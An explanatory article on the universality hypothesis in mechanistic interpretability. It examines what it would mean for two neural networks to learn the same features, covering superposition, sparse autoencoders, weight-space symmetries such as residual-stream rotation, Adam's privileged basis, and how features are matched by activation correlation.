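# Universality of neural network features: what it would mean for two networks to learn the same ones

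## The universality claim and the terms it uses

Universality is the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form in different neural networks. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge in a photograph. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity. The best-known version of the hypothesis comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay in the online journal *Distill*. Earlier researchers had proposed a similar idea under the name "convergent learning".

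The hypothesis depends almost entirely on the word "analogous", which the essay does not define. To see why it is hard to define, one needs to know what a feature is inside a network and how researchers find one.

### Features as directions

A neural network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer produces one number per neuron, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

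Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input. For example, a feature might take in a photograph and return a number for how strongly a curve of a certain orientation is present. They claim that such a function corresponds to a direction in the network, meaning a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. The feature's value is the dot product of the activation vector with the direction, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the curve direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A photograph with activation vector (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) gives 0.72 + 1.28 + 0 = 2.0, a strong reading. Another, with activation vector (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), gives 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0. The second photograph has no such curve, although the first neuron is active for both. A single neuron also corresponds to a direction, such as (1, 0, 0) for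 the first neuron.

Two networks can take in the same photographs, so one can compare their functions photograph by photograph. But the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) describes a mix of three particular neurons in the first network, and it has no meaning in the second until someone specifies which neurons there correspond to these three.

Many single neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier from which Olah and colleagues drew their examples, represent one clear feature, but others respond to several different things. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and explain them by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below and windows above. In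 the next layer, the car feature was spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little harm when two features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small false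 readings.

### Circuits and the residual stream

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their simplest example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, each of which takes its input mainly from cruder curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, connects an early curve detector to a full one of the same orientation, and the positive weights in that grid trace a curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along that curve. A person can see from these weights that the full detector fires where short tangent pieces line up along an arc.

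*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The stream is a vector that starts as the encoding of one token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer reads from it through one linear map and adds its output back through another. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have written. Nothing in this design singles out the stream's individual coordinates, which matters a great deal for comparing networks.

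### Sparse autoencoders and explained variance

If superposition is common, the neurons do not show where the features are, and someone has to find the directions. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 units, or latents. An SAE works in two steps:

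z = ReLU(E x + b)  (encode)

x̂ = D z + c  (decode)

Here x is the activation vector. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder direction of one latent, and each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent. The SAE computes a latent's activity by taking the dot product of its encoder direction with x, adding an offset from b, and applying ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's activity and adds the products to a constant vector c to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training penalises both the difference between x and x̂ and activity in z, so that only a few latents fire on any one input.

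Let x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) again, with c set to zero, and suppose there are three latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the same for encoding and decoding, and offsets 0, 0 and −0.1. The encoder gives 2.0, 0 and 0.4. The decoder gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.4), which matches x except that the last coordinate is 0.1 too low. Real dictionaries usually have far more latents than the layer has neurons. A latent's encoder direction, which determines when it fires, can also differ from its decoder direction, which determines what it then adds to the output.

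Explained variance measures how good the reconstructions are over many inputs. It is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared reconstruction errors to the summed squared distances of the activations from their mean. If a neuron has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four inputs, the mean is 4 and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Reconstructions of 2, 3, 5 and 6 have squared errors of 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Reconstructing every value as 4 scores 0. Reconstructions of 7, 5, 3 and 1, the right values in the wrong order, have squared errors that add up to 80 and score 1 − 80/20 = −3. A negative score means that guessing the mean every time would have been more accurate.

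High scores can also mislead, because directions count in proportion to their variance and a single direction with enormous variance can dominate the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance but, when the single dominant direction is excluded, leave 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained.

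### The three claims and the evidence of 2020

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues called deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues knew this when they chose the comparison, and they saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it might turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third claim.

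*Zoom In* offered the least evidence for its third claim, universality. For its first claim, it gave seven arguments about curve detectors alone. The researchers generated images that excite the neurons as much as possible, collected photographs that do so, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to show that as one detector stops responding, the next one starts. They also worked out the detection algorithm from the incoming weights, checked which later features use the detectors, and set weights by hand to imitate them. Follow-up articles studied the same neurons. *Curve Detectors* argued that they have no meaningful secondary function and that together they span all orientations. *Curve Circuits* (2021) presented a hand-built set of curve neurons whose responses approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. All of this work concerns one network, InceptionV1.

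Olah and colleagues had much less evidence that features recur in other networks. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, a pattern found where an object stands against a blurred background. They also mentioned seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the Places365 dataset instead of the more usual ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but left open whether such low-level vision features are typical or exceptional.

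That modesty was warranted. Four architectures are a reasonable range, but two families of features are a very small sample. Both families come from early layers and concern edges and boundaries, and every network on the list processes photographs. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of such a network learns Gabor filters, small striped patches that detect edges at a given angle, and a curve detector is fairly similar to an edge detector. Olah and colleagues also give no count of the features they looked for in a second network and failed to find.

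### Fur, dogs and a two-step test

Earlier researchers had compared networks more systematically, and some had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated. Olah and colleagues considered this suggestive but not decisive, because a fur-texture detector and a sophisticated dog-body detector, for example, could correlate strongly even though they are importantly different features.

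Detectors for different features can easily be highly correlated, as an invented example shows. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 100 show dogs and another 20 show cats, all of them furry. Network A's fur detector fires on all 120 furry animals, and network B's dog-body detector fires on the 100 dogs. The correlation between the two detectors is 0.90, but A's would presumably also fire on a fur coat, and B's on a hairless dog. More photographs of the same kind would not expose the difference, because they would include almost no cases that separate the two. Finding it requires creating such cases or examining how each network builds its detector.

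Olah and colleagues described two steps towards better evidence for universality. First, researchers would characterise several features and show rigorously that those features, and not just correlated ones, form in many networks. For curve detectors, that would mean repeating something like the seven arguments in each network. Second, they would find analogous features over several layers of several networks and show that the same weight structure forms between those features. If two networks both have early and full curve detectors, the weights connecting the early detectors to the full ones should trace a curve in both.

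Two networks can learn the same feature but compute it with different circuits. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then joins the two cases. Olah and colleagues remark that it could easily have used a cruder method, looking for eyes, fur and snout without regard to position. A second network that used the cruder method might also end up with a serviceable dog-head detector, but its circuit would be different.

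*Zoom In* did not carry out this programme, though later authors have sometimes written as if it had. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) credits it with demonstrating universality in image models and showing that the circuits behind the recurring features are analogous, but Olah and colleagues did not claim to have done either.

### What hangs on the answer

If universality were true in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues suggest, one could imagine researchers cataloguing features across networks in a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study the few networks that matter most to society and hope that new versions did not replace them each year. There may also be worlds in between, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh. Olah and colleagues compare the failure of universality to a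 biology in which every species has cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. One could still study the cells of a few important species, but a general science of cells would make little sense. Likewise, they think the failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to circuits research, because a correct account of a circuit in InceptionV1 stays correct even if other networks have different circuits.

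Universality matters most in practice for work on small networks. Chughtai and colleagues point out that if it holds, findings from small models will carry over to the large ones people use, and that if it fails, the field should put its effort into automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Universality also bears on what features are. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they think recurrence across networks is evidence that features have some existence beyond the individual model.

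### Where the claim is loose

Olah and colleagues give no criterion for "analogous", which makes it harder to say whether the third claim is true, and the possible criteria are quite different. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists four: two networks may produce the same outputs, reach them by the same computational steps, hold the same information in their representations, or have individual components that do the same specialised job. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes another, under which features match once the activation vectors of one network are rotated onto those of the other.

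Two networks can be alike by one criterion and different by another. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on the same tasks. The geometry of their activation vectors varied considerably with architecture, but the arrangement of their fixed points, the states at which a network's activity comes to rest, varied far less.

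The range of the claim is just as unsettled. "Across models and tasks" has no stated limit, but later papers have added one. Chughtai and colleagues restate the hypothesis for models trained on similar tasks, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) restates it for similar networks trained on similar data. These claims are weaker, so evidence for them is not yet evidence for the original. Gurnee and colleagues rightly insist that any measurement of universality should name what varies between the networks. They vary only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, because they assume this is the smallest possible change.

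Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a universal feature as one that "reliably forms" across models and tasks, but their 2020 claim does not specify whether most features are universal or only some. Gurnee and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of neurons in their language models consistently activate on the same inputs across five random seeds. The 2020 claim is too vague to determine whether this figure supports or refutes it.

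Some definitions of "feature" could make the universality claim true by definition. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues consider defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a more serious problem for the universality claim, because a property that failed to recur in large networks would not count as a feature.

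Chughtai and colleagues usefully split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are underlying principles to understand, but that any given network implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They trained small networks to compose the elements of mathematical groups, for example to work out which single reshuffling of five objects gives the same result as two reshufflings in a row. Mathematics supplies a finite list of possible features for such a task. All the networks they examined used the same general method, but across 50 random seeds on the five-object task, they learned different features from the list, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues count this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong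 universality.

Weak universality needs a more precise definition to be useful. If it requires only that some principles govern how networks learn, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) phrases it, then two networks with no features in common could both satisfy it. The group experiments support a more definite claim, that each network draws its features from a common set. A periodic table of features could then still exist even though no network contains all of it, and Chughtai and colleagues hope the same is true for real tasks. A network that solved the task with a feature missing from the table would count against this claim, but two networks with different selections from the table would not.

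## Why the same coordinates mean different things in different networks

The simplest criterion for two networks sharing a feature is that the same direction represents it in both. If (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents curves in one network, it should also represent curves in the other. This criterion fails for independently trained networks because changing a network's weights can move its features to new directions without changing any output. Two training runs can therefore end with the same function in different coordinates. Which changes are possible depends on the part of the network, so a looser criterion that makes sense for one part may not make sense for another.

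### Reordering a layer's neurons

Consider a hidden layer and the layer that reads from it:

h = ReLU(W x)

y = V h

Row 1 of W holds the incoming weights of the first neuron, and column 1 of V holds its outgoing weights. Swapping the first two rows of W and the first two columns of V swaps the first two entries of h. Each entry is still multiplied by its own outgoing weights, so y doesn't change. The same is true of any other reordering of the neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, and all of them compute the same function. So if neuron 7 detects curves in one network, there is no reason to expect neuron 7 to detect them in another.

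ReLU also allows rescaling, because doubling its input doubles its output. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves y unchanged. Other multipliers work too, but they must be positive because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

### Rotating the residual stream

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, not just reorder its coordinates, without changing the output. They used this result to choose convenient coordinates before deleting some to compress language models.

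Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left, including the embedding that starts it. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right, including the one that produces the final output. Where the original stream held x, the new one holds Qx. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotation preserves length, so if n(x) is the normalised vector in the original network, the new network has Q n(x). The layer's reading matrix W has become WQᵀ, and

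W Qᵀ Q n(x) = W n(x).

The layer therefore receives the same numbers as before, and its nonlinear steps give the same results. It now adds Qz to the stream instead of z, so the sum is Q(x + z). The stream that reaches the next layer is again the original rotated by Q, and the last Qᵀ cancels the rotation at the end.

The rotation in this example is two-dimensional and turns (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), an angle of about 53 degrees. The table follows one ReLU neuron that reads from the stream and writes back to it. The example omits normalisation before the output to keep the numbers short.

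| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| Stream divided by its length, 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| Neuron's reading weights | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.1) |
| Neuron's activity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neuron's writing weights | (−1, 2) | (−2.2, 0.4) |
| Stream after the neuron writes | (2, 6) | (−3.6, 5.2) |
| Output weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Output | 2.0 | 2.0 |

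Both networks output 2.0. In the original network, the direction (1, 0) gives this value. In the rotated network, the same direction gives −3.6 because the feature has moved to (0.6, 0.8).

Real normalisation steps usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, so rotating the network can change a neuron's activity. With gains of 2 and 1, the original neuron receives (1.2, 0.8) and has activity 1.6. If the rotated network applied the same gains to its own coordinates, its neuron would have activity 0.94. Folding the gains into the reading weights before rotating fixes this. The reading weights (1, 0.5) become (2, 0.5), which rotate to (0.8, 1.9), and the activity is 1.6 again.

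Normalisation also restricts the freedom to rotations, rather than every invertible linear map. A map that stretches some directions changes a vector's length by an amount that depends on the vector, so it does not commute with dividing by the length, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out. The freedom does extend to networks of different widths. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses rectangular matrices in place of Q to turn a transformer into a wider one with the same function. Directions in two such networks have different numbers of coordinates, so they cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate.

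### What LayerNorm's mean subtraction does

Many transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. The subtraction removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), so it treats that direction differently from all others. In the example, (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5), while the rotated vector (−1.4, 4.8) becomes (−3.1, 3.1). The two vectors started with equal lengths, but the second is now about six times as long as the first. Rotating before the subtraction gives the same result as rotating after it only if the rotation keeps the all-ones line in place. In a stream of 512 coordinates, that still leaves the other 511 dimensions free to rotate.

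Ashkboos and colleagues restore the full freedom of rotation by rewriting the network. They subtract the mean inside the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream, so the stream always has mean zero and LayerNorm no longer needs to subtract the mean. They fold the gains into the reading matrices as before. The rewritten network gives the same outputs and allows any rotation of the stream.

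### Where rotation stops working

The next layer can't undo a rotation applied inside a hidden layer before ReLU, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, a pair of ReLU neurons turns the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 0) both into (1, 0). If the 53-degree rotation is applied first, the inputs become (1.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8), which ReLU leaves unchanged because they have no negative entries. To undo the rotation, a matrix in the next layer would have to send both of these vectors to (1, 0). They point in different directions, so every vector in the plane is a combination of them, and the matrix would have to give every vector a second entry of zero. But the original layer's second neuron is sometimes active, for instance on the input (0, 1), so no matrix can undo the rotation.

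Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out the general rule in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For an activation function σ, they find the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. For ReLU, these are exactly the reorderings combined with positive rescalings. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, only the reorderings qualify. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies.

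*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) disguises a transformer's internal activations by rotating the residual stream, but its method can only reorder the neurons inside the feed-forward layers.

Individual coordinates can carry meaning in a layer whose activations can't be rotated without changing what the network computes. In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, though features often still don't.

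Godfrey and colleagues found signs of this incentive in trained networks. They counted how many units in a layer matched a concept people recognise, before and after rotating the layer's activations. Rotation reduced the count in an ordinary ResNet-50, an image classifier, but not in two networks without an activation function at that point. Looking for features in single neurons is therefore better justified in some layers than in others.

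### Whether trained networks share their neurons

A privileged basis limits how one network's coordinates can change without changing its function, but it does not guarantee that two networks put the same features on their neurons. In the workshop paper *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether they do.

Earlier work had suggested that wide networks might be nearly identical up to a reordering of their neurons. Once one network's neurons had been reordered to match another's, averaging the two networks' weights lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Brown and colleagues measured how well the reordered neurons correlated. As they widened a network up to 32-fold, the correlation hardly changed, although averaging lowered accuracy less. They explain this by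 saying that wide networks tolerate noise. Averaging a trained network with a random one also lowered accuracy less as width grew, though the random network had learned no features. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones.

They also checked whether any basis would work. They took a classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Then they did the same with the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. So the choice of basis matters, but many bases work equally well.

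*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers with different seeds, designs and training sets and found that their neurons line up better than chance. This result is more favourable to shared neurons than that of Brown and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Brown and colleagues asked how close the match comes to perfect, and neurons can match better than chance while still falling far short of a perfect match.

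Brown and colleagues brought two networks' bases closer together by copying the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, freezing them and training the remaining blocks from a fresh start. The later neurons then matched significantly better in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each of which has a residual stream. The early layers apparently determine much of the basis that later layers use.

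### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

If nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinates, each feature should spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature in a random direction contributes around 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to each one. But Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, a few coordinates took values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters.

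They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, so a stream without a privileged basis should have a kurtosis of about 3. The real stream's kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the same activations were randomly rotated.

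LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, but they were at least as strong when it was replaced with a version that does not subtract the mean and has a single gain for the whole vector. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which was tested by rotating a trained model in the way derived above. The model's average loss rose by a tiny amount, much less than the difference between two seeds, so the symmetry holds in practice.

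Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and their streams scored about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When every read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, only small traces remained. By elimination, they suspected that the outliers came from Adam, the usual training rule for transformers, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight, but they did not claim to have proved it.

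Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent it stayed near 0, although that run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive, and it is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis in their model. In other models, Adam may not be the only cause. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues which found that the training rule and the normalisation jointly affect outliers.

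Comparing literal directions still fails as a test of whether two networks learned the same features, even when the networks have outlier coordinates. Adam treats all coordinates alike at the start, so with the usual random starting weights, every coordinate is equally likely to become the outlier.

### Why a random rotation is to be expected

The symmetry of the stream also lets us predict how two independent runs will relate, provided two conditions hold. First, the distribution of starting weights must be rotation-invariant, meaning a set of starting weights and its rotated version are equally likely. Independent normal draws with equal variance satisfy this. Second, training must commute with rotation, so that rotating the starting weights and then training gives the same result as training first and then rotating.

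Plain gradient descent meets the second condition when the loss does not change under rotation. Write Qθ for the rotated version of the weights θ. Because the loss is the same at θ and at Qθ, the gradient at Qθ is the rotated gradient, Qg. A step of size η from Qθ leads to

Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg),

which is the rotated version of the ordinary step. The same is true of every later step, provided both runs see the same data in the same order. A finished network and its rotated version are therefore equally likely results of training.

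Let R be the rotation that best maps the activation vectors of network A onto those of network B, which a Procrustes fit can compute. If A's training had started from weights rotated by a rotation Q, it would have ended as the rotated version of A. The best rotation onto B would then have been RQᵀ, which first undoes Q and then applies R. Since both starts were equally likely, R and RQᵀ have the same distribution for every Q. Only the Haar distribution, under which every rotation is equally likely, has this property.

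This argument doesn't depend on the data or on what the networks learned. Suppose A learned English, B learned chess notation, and they have no features in common. The rotation that best fits their activations would still be Haar-distributed. A random-looking R is therefore not evidence that two networks share features. That evidence has to come from how well A's vectors match B's after the rotation.

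Ordinary transformers can break the second condition even with gradient descent. Folding the gains into the weights works for a finished network, but during training a separate gain for each coordinate ties learning to those coordinates. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) studies a closely related symmetry, rotation of a network's inputs. It lists other exceptions, including Adam and similar update rules, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and starting weights that are not spherically symmetric.

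### What changes with Adam

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so on the first step every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. If the gradient is (−3, −4), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). Under the 53-degree rotation, the gradient becomes (1.4, −4.8) and the step becomes proportional to (−1, 1). Rotating the original step would instead give (−0.2, 1.4), so Adam does not commute with the rotation. Gradient descent does, because its step is proportional to (3, 4) before the rotation and to (−1.4, 4.8) after it, which is (3, 4) rotated. Adam still commutes with reordering the coordinates and with flipping their signs, since neither changes the size of any coordinate.

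The effect is easy to detect in a real transformer. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose weights differed by a rotation inside the attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. With gradient descent, the two copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of copies that started with a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the matrices that control attention differed by 56%, after allowing for the rotation. Singh tested rotations inside the heads, not rotations of the residual stream, but the algebra is the same.

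Adam may also benefit from the coordinates it works in. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well when the weight space is randomly rotated. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that rotations inserted into the residual stream did no harm, which suggests that the useful coordinates are elsewhere in the network.

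For Adam-trained models, then, the symmetry argument guarantees only that reordering the coordinates or, with RMSNorm, flipping their signs leaves the distribution of R unchanged. R could be a Haar rotation, but many other distributions also meet this requirement. For example, two Adam runs could settle on the same special axes and differ only in their order and signs. R would then be a signed permutation, a matrix that shuffles the coordinates and flips the signs of some of them. Only measurement can show whether R is closer to a signed permutation or to a Haar rotation.

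The answer may change as training methods change. Singh proves that Muon, a newer training rule, commutes with the rotations he studied, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the large language models trained with it. The argument for Haar rotations would apply to such a model only if everything else that acts on the stream, including the embedding and the gains, also preserved the symmetry.

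### How far a random rotation lies from the identity

A common way to measure a rotation's size is its distance from the identity matrix I, which changes nothing. Subtract I from R, square all the entries, add them up and take the square root. The squared entries of R add up to d, the number of coordinates, because each of its d columns has length 1. Those of I also add up to d. The cross terms contribute −2 times the trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries. So

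‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

Flipping the sign of a column leaves the Haar distribution unchanged, so each diagonal entry averages zero. The average squared distance is therefore 2d, and the typical distance is about √(2d), or 32 for d = 512. Individual rotations vary little from this. The squares in each column add up to 1, so each entry has variance 1/d. The sign flips also make the diagonal entries uncorrelated, so their sum, the trace, has variance 1. A trace of 1 or −1 changes the distance only to 31.97 or 32.03.

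A measured distance of 32 is nevertheless weak evidence for a Haar rotation, because it shows only that the trace is close to zero. The fixed matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, has a trace of zero and a distance of exactly 32. The derivation also used only reorderings and sign flips, under which Adam is symmetric too. A random signed permutation has the same typical distance, so a distance of 32 does not distinguish between the two possibilities for Adam. It is also well below the maximum distance of 2√d, or about 45, which R = −I attains.

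### Why the eigenvalue test passes too easily

The eigenvalues of a rotation carry more information than its trace. They lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, mostly in mirror-image pairs, and each pair gives the angle by which R turns one plane. For a large Haar rotation, they spread almost uniformly around the circle, as *Critical points of random polynomials and characteristic polynomials of random matrices* (2014) notes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is therefore a natural way to compare the measured angles with the expected ones. At each point on the circle, the test compares the share of measured angles below that point with the expected share, then takes the largest gap. Its p-value is the probability that independent draws from the expected distribution would produce a gap at least that large.

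The eigenvalues of a single Haar-random rotation repel each other, so they are spaced much more evenly around the circle than independent points, which form clusters and leave large gaps. *Fisher-Hartwig Asymptotics and Log-Correlated Fields in Random Matrix Theory* (2023) illustrates the difference with a picture. The number of eigenvalues in the right half of the circle, out of 512, typically differs from 256 by only one or two, compared with about 11 for independent points.

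This evenness makes the largest gap far smaller than it would be if the angles were independent, as the test assumes. For 512 independent angles the largest gap is typically about 0.04. For a Haar rotation it is several times smaller, so the test returns a p-value close to 1. If the test were properly calibrated, true Haar rotations would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of values near 1 suggests that the independence assumption is wrong. McCann reports p ≈ 1.000 for rotations between language models and tests each rotation separately to deal with the dependence. This does not remove it, because the dependence is between the eigenvalues of a single rotation.

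A fair test would compare the measured gap with the gaps of simulated Haar rotations. These are easy to generate by filling a matrix with independent normal draws, then adjusting its columns one after another until they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

A random signed permutation would also pass the uncalibrated test. It moves coordinates in closed cycles, and each cycle's eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle. A random reordering of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, and each can put the count of eigenvalues in any arc off by at most one. The largest gap is therefore at most about 7/512, or 0.014, far below 0.04. Distinguishing a signed permutation from a random rotation requires measuring directly how far R lies from the nearest signed permutation. McCann made a similar comparison with unsigned permutations and found that R was about as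 far from the nearest one as a random rotation would be.

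## Features matched by what they respond to

Two independently trained networks have no coordinates in common, but they can process the same inputs, so two features can be counted as the same if they respond alike to those inputs. This criterion fits Olah and colleagues' definition of a feature as a function of the input. Two functions that give the same value for every possible input are the same function, whichever neurons compute them. But researchers can only test a finite sample of inputs, so they have to decide how similar two features' activations on that sample must be to count as a match.

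### Activation correlation

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activations a₁, …, aₙ of a unit in one network and b₁, …, bₙ of a unit in the other. If ā and b̄ are the two means, the correlation is

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

The correlation equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 when the lists have no linear relationship. The formula contains no weights or directions, so reordering a network's neurons, rescaling them or rotating its residual stream leaves the correlation unchanged.

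Suppose unit A has activations 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on six sentences. A unit B with activations 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 correlates perfectly with A. A unit C with activations 0, 0, 0, 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of only 0.5 with A, although it fires on exactly the same sentences. Correlation therefore doesn't separate which inputs a unit fires on from how strongly it fires on each.

The score also depends on the sample. If we add six sentences on which neither A nor C fires, their correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and adding more such sentences moves it towards 0.71. A sample can also lack the inputs that would distinguish two features, as with the fur and dog-body detectors.

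Researchers can find a unit's counterpart by correlating the unit with every unit in the other network and choosing the one with the highest score. Under this many-to-one rule, several units can have the same counterpart. If one network has three near-copies of a comma detector and the other has only one comma detector, all three copies match it. A one-to-one rule gives each unit a different counterpart, so two of the copies get poor matches. The Hungarian algorithm computes the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Under either rule, some scores will be fairly high by chance when there are hundreds of thousands of candidates, so the results mean little without a null comparison.

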